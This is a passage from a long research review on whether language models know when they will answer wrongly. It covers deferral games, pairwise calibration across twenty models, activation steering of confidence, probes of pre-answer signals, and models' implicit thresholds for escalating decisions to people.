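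This looks worse for the models than the Delegate Game, where many showed some self-knowledge without written reasoning, but the two games test for different kinds of ignorance. A model that can't recall when a patch came out may have several weak candidate answers, and that could push it towards delegating. In the container game, the model has just read that the ball went into the bag, so "ball" may remain its most likely answer by a wide margin. If so, it has no internal uncertainty to detect and has to infer from the story that its information could be out of date.

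The payoffs also complicate the comparison. Asking nets at most half a point, so it is worthwhile only if the model thinks its old information has less than a 50% chance of still being right. A model that expected the ball to stay where it was would be right to pass. The ten human players generally did well, which suggests the intended reading came naturally to people. But some of the models' failures to ask may reflect a different guess about what the other characters did, rather than a failure to notice that they had left the room.

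## Whether the decision reflects the model's own confidence or the apparent difficulty of the question

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Both answer the same 60 questions correctly and miss the same 20. Of the remaining 20, the first model alone gets ten right and the second alone gets the other ten, so each scores 70. The first model is then allowed to defer on 30 questions, which it chooses only by how hard they look. It picks the 20 that both models miss. The 20 that only one model gets right all look about equally hard, so it picks ten of those at random.

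On average, 25 of the first model's 30 deferrals fall on questions it would have got wrong. The correlation between deferring and being wrong is about 0.76, compared with 0.3 for the best result in the Delegate Game after correction for surface cues. But on the contested questions, where the two models differ, the first model's choices are no better than chance, so the second model could adopt the same choices and do equally well.

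Whether this matters depends on what happens to a deferred question. If a wrong answer loses a point and abstaining scores zero, abstaining on the questions that look hard raises the first model's expected score from 40 to 60. If the first model instead delegates those questions to the second model, the team can expect 70 right answers, the same as either model would get alone, because the second model also misses 25 of the 30 questions. The team would have got 80 if the first model had delegated exactly the questions it would miss.

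The argument from good deferral to self-knowledge has three premises:

1. The model defers more often on questions it would get wrong.
2. It could not do so unless it had some information, when it chose, about whether it would be right.
3. That information concerns the model's own knowledge, and nobody could get it from the question alone.

The model in the example satisfies the first two premises, since its deferrals track its errors and a question's surface cues are informative, but it fails the third. Controls for surface cues, like those in the Delegate Game, only partly support that premise.

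A more general check is to compare the model with an outside observer, such as another language model. If the observer predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, there is no reason to think the first model is using information about itself that the observer lacks.

### Twenty models on the same questions

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison with 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks, or sets of test questions: general knowledge (SQuAD), mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contract clauses (LegalBench), two collections of competition mathematics (MathBench and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). They took 421 to 1,000 questions from each. They withheld any help that normally came with a question, such as a Wikipedia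 passage or a list of options.

Before attempting a question, each model had to predict whether it could answer correctly without that help. It wrote a brief explanation and then a true-or-false verdict. The verdict had no consequences, so the model was making a prediction rather than choosing whether to defer. Still, a model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should also be good at deciding when to defer.

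Moran and Whiting first estimated how many separate scales of difficulty lay behind the verdicts. Ordinary correlations are misleading here because some models reply yes much more readily than others. If one model replies yes to the 30 easiest of 100 questions and another replies yes to the 80 easiest, their verdicts have a correlation of only 0.33, even though both models rank the questions identically.

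A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model reaches its verdict by comparing a hidden signal, which follows a bell curve, with its own threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' signals that would produce the observed number of questions to which both said yes. If the signals were unrelated, the expected number would be 24 (30% of 80). Here it is 30, the most possible, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

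Factor analysis then finds the few underlying scales that best reproduce the correlations between the models. One scale accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden signals on the general-knowledge questions and 48% on MMLU-Pro. So the models largely treated the same factual questions as hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they replied no.

A single scale does not fully explain the pattern. On the general-knowledge questions, a second scale accounted for 29% of the variation, though Moran and Whiting argue that models with very high or very low rates of yes responses inflate that figure. On the contract questions, the first two scales were nearly equal, at 36% and 31%. Moran and Whiting treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because they violated the bell-curve assumption.

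If models miss the same questions, then models that know themselves well will agree about which questions are difficult, so agreement alone doesn't count against self-knowledge. A single scale did account for about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions the models got right, but it matched the confidence scale poorly. The correlation between questions' positions on the two scales was 0.59 across all the questions, and it fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting dropped the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. Some of that fall is automatic, because cutting off both ends of a scale weakens most correlations.

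Their second analysis, pairwise calibration, bears more directly on whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability. Suppose model A replies yes and model B replies no on ten questions, the replies are reversed on ten more, and exactly one model gets each question right. If the more confident model is right on eight questions in each group, the pairwise calibration is 0.6. If it is right on five in each group, the pairwise calibration is 0, and the difference in confidence does not predict which model will be right. The full statistic, a rank correlation called Kendall's τ-b, also includes the questions on which the models give the same reply.

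Covariances show the logic more plainly. Let c be a model's verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Then

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B) − cov(c_A, p_B) − cov(c_B, p_A).

The two positive terms measure how accurately each model predicts its own results, and the two negative terms measure how accurately it predicts the other model's. If both models judge only by how difficult a question looks, as in the opening example, each predicts the other's results as accurately as its own, and the terms cancel.

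Mean pairwise calibration was 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. These values are above chance, but differences in overall ability can explain them. Suppose a strong model and a weak one rate the difficulty of questions in the same way, and each has a rough estimate of its own ability. On moderately difficult questions, only the strong model will reply yes and only the strong model will be right, even though neither has any information about a particular question except how hard it looks. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench. That comparison includes fewer pairs, so it could miss a very small effect.

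They also asked a few models for the same verdict 20 times and used the proportion of yeses as a finer measure of confidence. On the general-knowledge questions, this measure separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.751 for the average verdict of all the models. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. An average over many models has less noise than one model's verdicts, so it could predict better even if each model had some private information. A better test would be whether adding a model's own verdict to the average improves the prediction.

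### Solving the problem to find out

On MathBench, the more confident of two models tended to do better, even when their overall accuracy was similar. Moran and Whiting traced this to how some models reached their verdicts. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models post-trained for step-by-step reasoning often worked through it in the explanation and based the verdict on how the attempt went. The effect came from pairs of one model with this training and one without, which had a median pairwise calibration of 0.129. Pairs of the same kind showed no significant effect.

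Moran and Whiting counted these cases with a program that looks for five signs of a solution, including mathematical notation, phrases such as "therefore" and a length of more than 120 words. It flags any response with at least three. They had no labelled examples to test it on and checked it by reading a sample, so the rates are approximate, but Moran and Whiting describe the difference between the two kinds of model as obvious.

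They also take the lack of an effect between two reasoning models as a sign that both were computing rather than introspecting. That doesn't quite follow, because two models that both attempt a problem should still differ when only one gets stuck. Perhaps that seldom happened, or perhaps a finished attempt leads to a yes whether or not it is correct. But the responses contain the solutions, which is enough to undermine the apparent exception.

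The same thing could happen in any test that lets a model write before it chooses, and if the developer hides the reasoning, the experimenter may never notice. The deferrals might be excellent, but the model would be judging an attempt it had already made, so it would not save the effort that an early deferral would.

Most experimenters deal with this by switching reasoning off. Ackerman ran most of his models without it, and in the multiple-choice games they could respond with only one letter. With people, the 850-millisecond limit in the recall-or-calculate experiments served the same purpose. Neither method rules out a very quick attempt. A network may retrieve a short fact while it is still processing the question, so switching reasoning off works better for competition mathematics than for trivia. It also doesn't show how the same model would behave with reasoning on, which is how people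 are likely to use it for hard problems. To test that, an experimenter could record the reasoning and exclude every trial in which the model reaches an answer before deciding whether to answer or defer.

### Evidence for knowledge specific to the model

The concern about shared difficulty goes back to an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models to estimate the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know", before proposing any answer. For each training question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. They then added an output to the network that produces a single number at the end of the question, and trained it on those counts.

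After training on trivia, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It transferred unevenly to other tasks, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Its estimates also changed with context. The model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. A fixed rating of difficulty could not change like that, but the change isn't evidence of private knowledge either, because anyone could see that the article makes the question easier.

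Kadavath and colleagues recognized that their models might only be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they took two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for model A and 826 for model B).

| Set of trivia questions | Mean estimate from model A | Mean estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|
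| A right, B wrong | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B right, A wrong | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimate is about six percentage points higher on the questions it can answer. General difficulty can't explain this crossover, because it would push both models' estimates in the same direction. A second check was less clear, since model B was a better starting point than A for learning to predict B's results (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but A had no such advantage in predicting its own. The comparison is still a good one, but these models are long out of date and had special training for the task, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model decides to defer.

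In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked stronger models to predict their own behaviour instead of their accuracy. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of its responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. Extra training examples hardly helped GPT-4o predict Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

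The advantage didn't extend to every kind of behaviour. The models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would switch its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", at 76.5% against 74.5%. Binder and colleagues also point out that a model that can predict its own answer may not know whether that answer is true.

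Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama are so different that each might predict the other badly even if neither has special access to itself. The model doing the predicting should be nearly identical to the one it predicts. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seeds. For each model, they compared the probabilities it assigned to sentences and words with its replies to direct questions, such as which of two sentences is better English.

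If a model had access to its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. The more similar two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than expected from this relationship.

The two results may both be right, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and before such training Binder's models did only about as well as always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues also ran an experiment that partly answers the objection. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7% of the time, even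 though the two versions of the model are closely related. Song's null result concerns grammar and word choice, so it may not apply to whether a model knows it can answer a question.

The most relevant positive evidence comes from predicting whether a model will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the question. Over all the questions, classifiers that used a different model's activations usually did just as well. But the models got the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, which makes it easy to predict one model's correctness from another's activations.

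On the factual questions where the results differed, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect AUROC. They had no advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success with facts depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect.

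Testing only the questions on which the models disagree may exaggerate the advantage of using a model's own activations. If the outside model's activations reflect whether that model will be right, they will give the wrong prediction for the first model on these questions. That would still be evidence of model-specific information, but in the outside model. Even if a classifier can extract this information, that doesn't show that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

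### What would separate the two explanations

A signal this weak could easily disappear in a yes-or-no verdict. If model A has a 95% chance of being right and model B has a 60% chance, both may reply yes and would then count as equally confident. Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no verdicts partly because models from different companies use numerical scales differently, which would make their scores harder to compare.

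A model's stated verdict can also fail to reflect what it can do. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named a brown, fibrous coal when asked directly, but answered that it did not know when the prompt began with "Do you know the answer?" Similarly, Moran and Whiting found that a simple classifier that counted features of the question and the explanation, such as hedging words, beat the model's repeated verdicts on three of the six benchmarks. On the contract questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance, while the classifier reached 0.788. The question's features alone gave 0.662, so the explanation apparently contained useful information that the verdict did not reflect.

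Moran and Whiting's results are therefore strong evidence against using such verdicts to decide which model should answer a question, but weaker evidence about deferral, where a model has to act and better choices lead to higher payoffs.

A better test would combine a real choice to defer with Kadavath's comparison. It would run two models with similar accuracy through the baseline test several times, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge. It would keep the questions that one model reliably gets right and the other reliably misses, with some favoring each model. Each model would then answer or defer with a single token, under fixed payoffs and with reasoning off.

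Suppose model A chooses to answer 70% of the questions that only A can answer correctly and 55% of those that only model B can. If the first group just looks easier, B should show a similar preference, perhaps choosing to answer 65% and 50%. Both differences are then 15 points, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. If B instead chooses to answer 50% of the first group and 60% of the second, its difference is −10 points. The gap between the models is then 25 points, which general difficulty can't explain. The corresponding gap in Kadavath's table is about 12 points. Ackerman's data might already support a rough version of this test, because his 17 models were given questions from the same collections. One could check whether GPT-4o's delegations match its own baseline results more closely than they match Grok 3's.

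Even a clear crossover would not rule out the possibility, which Ackerman acknowledged, that a model may have learned which subjects it is weak at. To rule this out, an experimenter could copy a model and teach the copy a set of invented facts. Both versions would see the same questions, but only the copy would know the answers. If the copy answered and the original deferred, the appearance of the questions could not explain the difference.

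The copy might still be responding to familiar names, as people did when the arithmetic problems looked familiar. So its training should also mention some invented people and places without giving the fact the test will ask for. If the copy answers those questions too, it is relying on familiarity. If it defers on them and answers only where it has learned the fact, its choices depend on what it knows.

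## How internal confidence leads a model to answer or abstain

Even if a model defers mostly on questions it is unsure about, uncertainty may not be the reason, because something in the question could cause both. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports a likely case. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, declined to answer 147 of 784 factual questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly every such question named a year. The model never declined the obscure questions about earlier events, although it answered about two-thirds of them incorrectly. A recent date makes a wrong answer more likely, and it may separately trigger a learned habit of declining. If so, uncertainty and refusal would occur together, but raising the model's confidence would not make it answer.

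Statistical controls can miss such a common cause, so a stronger test is to change the model's confidence without changing the question and see whether the decision changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) attempted this in a four-phase experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

One account divides the decision into two stages. First, the model forms some level of confidence as it processes the question. Then it compares that confidence with a threshold, and answers or abstains. An experimenter can therefore try to change the decision by shifting either the confidence or the threshold. The account describes what the model computes but doesn't specify which parts of the network do it.

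### Measuring confidence before offering the choice

In Phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to four-option multiple choice. The models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant. They picked the constant on a separate set of questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. A constant of 4, for example, turns odds of 55 to 1 between two options into 2.7 to 1, without changing which option is more likely. In another run, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence in ten bands, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

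Phase 2 repeated the questions and added a fifth option, to abstain. Gemma abstained on 27% of the questions, Qwen on 44%, GPT-4o on 57% and DeepSeek on 82%. The researchers used each model's confidence from Phase 1 to predict these choices. Phase 1 had no option to abstain, so that option could not have influenced the confidence measure.

The prediction came from a logistic model:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b_C × C + b_D × D))

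Here C is the Phase 1 confidence, and D is how easy the question is, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when b₀ + b_C × C + b_D × D is zero, so the implied threshold is

C* = −(b₀ + b_D × D) / b_C.

For Gemma, b₀ is 2.692, b_C is −5.575 and b_D is −0.837, and the average question has a D of 0.66. The threshold is therefore (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575, or about 38%. The threshold is soft, so Gemma has about a 64% chance of abstaining when its confidence is ten points below it and about a 36% chance when its confidence is ten points above.

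The same calculation gives 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues report 77%, which matches their regression with every predictor included. Their regression with confidence alone gives 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The inferred threshold depends a good deal on which other predictors the regression includes, so small differences between models mean little.

Confidence was by far the best predictor of when GPT-4o abstained. Its standardized effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or the strongest of ten numerical summaries of the question's meaning. Even with all of these included, the regression had a pseudo-R² of only 0.139, where 0 means that the predictors don't help and 1 means that they predict every choice.

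The rival predictors were also fairly weak. The ten summaries kept only 23% of the variation in the language representations they came from, and the rivals didn't include another model's confidence on the same questions. Phase 2 therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o's choices followed its own confidence or an estimate of difficulty that most models share.

Choosing which questions to answer also didn't improve GPT-4o's accuracy much. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. It gave 337 fewer right answers in Phase 2 and 229 fewer wrong ones.

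### Shifting the model's confidence from inside

Phase 3 used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers tested only Gemma, since steering requires access to the model's internals. To make the vector, they selected 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the two probabilities were close. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The vector was the first group's average activation minus the second group's. Adding it should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence.

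The researchers tried steering Gemma on 500 other questions. It abstained on about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The last two figures are averages over the layers where steering worked best. The questions were the same each time, so their surface cues can't explain the change, and something along the steering vector affects whether Gemma abstains.

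It is less clear whether the vector represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining. The abstention option had an average probability of 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group. The vector may therefore directly raise or lower the probability of the abstention option, in addition to any effect on how sure Gemma is of its answer.

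Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to separate these possibilities. This kind of analysis splits the effect of an intervention into the parts that pass through different intermediate steps. The first step they measured was redistributed confidence, which is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. The second was a change in policy, which is a change in how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer. Redistributed confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and policy for 26%. These shares are approximate because effects in a logistic model do not add up exactly.

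The first measure has the same problem as the vector. Gemma always wrote its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every answer. A measure built from the gap between those probabilities is bound to predict abstention well.

Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37, the other three answers together have 0.38, and abstaining has 0.25. Steering then doubles the raw weight of the abstention option and changes nothing else. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best answer has 0.30 and abstaining has 0.40, so Gemma abstains. The analysis would count this as redistributed confidence, even though the answers' probabilities relative to one another haven't changed. A better measure would use only the four answers' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, and would show no change in confidence here.

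Other steering experiments suggest this concern is realistic. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made separate vectors for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase. In Qwen3-4B, a vector made from one kind of prompt also changed how often the model abstained on the others, and the vectors pointed in partly similar directions. Since harmful requests have little to do with missing knowledge, a "confidence" vector may partly change a general tendency to decline.

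Kazei found that steering could make Qwen3-1.7B begin its reply like a refusal every time, but only about a third of those replies were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals equally often. The steering vector seems to have controlled how the reply began more than the model's estimate of whether it knew the answer. In Phase 3, Gemma's whole reply was one option number, so that experiment could not have distinguished these two effects.

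The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about video, reports a steering experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B. Steering raised abstention on the control questions from 11% to 54% when the prompt guided the model towards considering abstention, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. This matters for Phase 3, which used a prompt that encouraged caution.

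### Telling the model which threshold to use

Phase 4 tested the second stage. The researchers told each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to choose the fifth option if the estimate was below a stated threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The fifth option now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, so choosing it was not strictly an abstention.

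All four models deferred more often when the instructed threshold was higher, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they deferred on. In GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had almost equal standardized effects, 1.09 and 1.03.

One way to measure how closely a model followed the instruction is to find the instructed threshold at which it would defer half the time for a given confidence. If the model followed the instruction exactly, this threshold would equal its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold was −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence, which gives about 46% at 80% confidence.

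| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Rise in Phase 4 threshold per point of confidence | Phase 4 threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 0.66 | 54% |

The order of the models on this measure is not very reliable, because the figures in the last column leave out the regression's difficulty term. By those figures, every model deferred too readily, and DeepSeek came closest to following its instructions. Adding the term for a question of average difficulty raises Gemma's figure to about 62% and DeepSeek's to about 96%, which would mean that DeepSeek answered too readily.

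None of the models switched sharply from answering to deferring. At a fixed confidence, the instructed threshold had to rise by about 43 points to increase GPT-4o's chance of deferring from 50% to 80%. The models may also have deferred more because they were offered a perfect adviser and faced no penalty for asking it.

With the original wording, Gemma deferred less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma defer every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can respond to a threshold under a favourable wording, but not how well it usually responds.

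### What the design leaves open

The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct one. Every question did have a correct option. A model could therefore abstain because it judged all four options wrong, rather than because it didn't know which was right. The warning could also lower a model's confidence. If a model took it to mean that one question in five had no correct option, its 60% confidence in an answer would fall to 48%. So the abstention rates and implied thresholds may be quite different without the warning.

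A follow-up by one of the researchers, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), partly addresses this. Models first answered a question and later decided whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". When the prompt left out its cautionary clause, the models abstained less overall, but still more often after wrong answers than after right ones. This pattern doesn't seem to depend on the warning, at least when a model judges an answer it has already given.

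A more serious problem is that the abstention option competed with the answers for a single token, as in the Delegate Game. Competition alone would produce a smooth relationship between Phase 1 confidence and abstention, and fitting the logistic model would give an implied threshold even if the network never compared anything with one. The instruction in Phase 4 might likewise work by making the fifth option more or less likely on every question. The two-stage account describes the choices well, but these data don't show that the stages exist separately inside the model. A decision-only version of the task, like the one in Ackerman's experiments, would help settle this.

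Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for a reliable regression with many predictors. However, 4% of 1,000 questions is about 40 abstentions, enough to check roughly whether Llama abstained on the questions where it was least confident. Without that check, the finding that confidence guided every model's choices applies only to models that abstained fairly often. Llama may have had a useful confidence signal but abstained only when its confidence was very low, or it may have had no useful signal.

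### Why stated confidence adds something

The confidence ratings from Phase 1 separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Yet they improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probabilities and the rival predictors. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. The ratings came from a separate run with no option to abstain, so competition between tokens in that run can't explain the improvement.

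One explanation is that both measures are imperfect readings of a single internal signal. Two such readings together can predict abstention better than either alone. In Gemma, activations just before the answer did contain nearly all the information that each measure provides about the other. They also predicted abstention better than the two measures combined.

The follow-up suggests instead that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Across eight models and several question sets, Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Some gap would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because if a model abstains whenever its rating falls below a certain level, its decisions are easy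 to predict from the rating.

To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, in the four models without written reasoning. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, so it was not just noise. But it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49, and it should have done better if it were further evidence about the answer. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is right, which is reasonable for one-letter answers.

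Google's Gemma 4 31B showed the same split internally. Kumaran trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on activations from just after the model answered, before it was told that it could abstain. The probes predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness of its answer with only 0.66. A steering vector made from activations at high and low stated confidence, with the part shared with token probabilities removed, also changed how often the model abstained. These activations came from a run with no abstention option, so the option could not contaminate the vector, which was the main flaw in the earlier steering experiment. But the model was judging an answer it had already given. At the end of the question, before any answer, the probes reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

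### Signals present before the answer

To decide in advance whether to answer, a model needs information that is available before it produces the answer. In Kumaran's experiments, whether the model was right depended partly on which wrong options it was shown, so the question alone may have given little indication of whether it would be right. Questions without answer options allow a better test of whether models decide in advance.

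In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in six open models at the last token of each trivia question. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model then answered incorrectly from the average for questions it answered correctly. The further a new question's activations lie along the resulting direction, the more likely the model is predicted to answer correctly. For Llama 3.3 70B, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.826 on new trivia questions and 0.880 on naming the country a city is in, but 0.499, about chance, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. No model did much better on GSM8K, so the signal seems to concern remembered facts.

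They also trained a classifier on the text of the questions, without access to the model's activations. On trivia, it did better than the activations for five of the six models, so much of the signal could come from which topics are hard. But it did worse on new kinds of question. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.846 on trivia to 0.710 on cities, while the activations rose from 0.796 to 0.880. The activations evidently contain information beyond which trivia topics are hard. That could be the model's chance of being right, or just how familiar the subject is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral gave correctly, Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin had some of the highest scores.

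In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did find a usable signal in mathematics and programming by training probes directly on those subjects. On a set of competition problems, however, the activations reflected how hard human students had found each problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more clearly than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). The signal also weakened as models reasoned for longer. Activations recorded before a long attempt can't reflect what the model will discover during it. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

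Whether a model will decline can be easier to predict than whether it will be right. Kazei compared probes of models' internal states with the best of several predictors that used only the prompt, such as its words, length and dates. The probes were more accurate at telling refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. They were about three points better at most at predicting whether Qwen would be right, which was within the noise. Qwen's internal state before it replies holds information about whether it will refuse that the prompt doesn't reveal, but little extra about whether it will be right.

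Familiar names seem to be part of what leads a model to attempt an answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Some features in Google's Gemma models were active almost exclusively on names of people and things familiar to the model, and others on unfamiliar names. When the researchers boosted a feature for familiar names while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent facts about him. Kazei notes that Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress refusals.

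This is causal evidence about name recognition, a signal that comes before the answer. It resembles the arithmetic experiments in which people expected to recall an answer because the problem looked familiar. A model can recognise a scientist's name but be unable to give her birth year correctly, and a feature that responds to the name would still make the model more likely to answer.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a model judges whether it can answer a question. They corrupted the name in the question, which disrupted the model's yes-or-no reply about whether it could answer. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones restored the reply. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, this worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work had located the recall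 of facts about a third of the way through, so the judgement could draw on what the model had retrieved.

Teaching a model new facts doesn't automatically update its yes-or-no judgement of whether it can answer a question, as it should if that judgement simply reported what the model had retrieved. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on facts and found that accuracy rose in all of them, while the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. Most of the falls were small, but Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC went from 0.739 to 0.519 as its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, which left it barely better than chance at telling which questions it could answer.

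## Whether models defer when deferring pays

A model whose confidence guides its choices can still defer badly, because it may misjudge its chance of being right or fail to act on a good estimate. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and deferring scores zero. Answering is then better than deferring only when the model's chance of being right is above 80%. A model with a 60% chance loses a point on average if it answers (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1), whether it answers because it overestimates its chance at 90% or despite correctly estimating it at 60%.

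Experimenters can separate the two faults in two ways. One is to have an outside rule make the choice by comparing the model's own estimate with 80%. A model with an accurate estimate then stops losing points, while an overconfident one keeps losing them. The other is to set payoffs that make one option worse whatever the model's chances are. No estimate could justify choosing that option, so a model that chooses it has failed to act on the payoffs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have used both methods, and their results differ on which fault does more damage.

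### The thresholds models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to predict real human decisions taken from records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan or which of two films a person would prefer. In the first turn, the model made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second, it saw its prediction and decided in retrospect whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

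Most cases included a hint, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint effectively gives the model the probability that a sensible prediction is right. If two models escalate at very different rates after seeing the same figure, they probably differ more in their escalation thresholds than in their self-knowledge.

To estimate each model's threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They then found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, where the model is as likely to act as to escalate. If an error is k times as bad as an escalation, the threshold should be 1 − 1/k. The last column below gives the value of k that would justify each model's threshold.

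| Model | Implicit threshold | How many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

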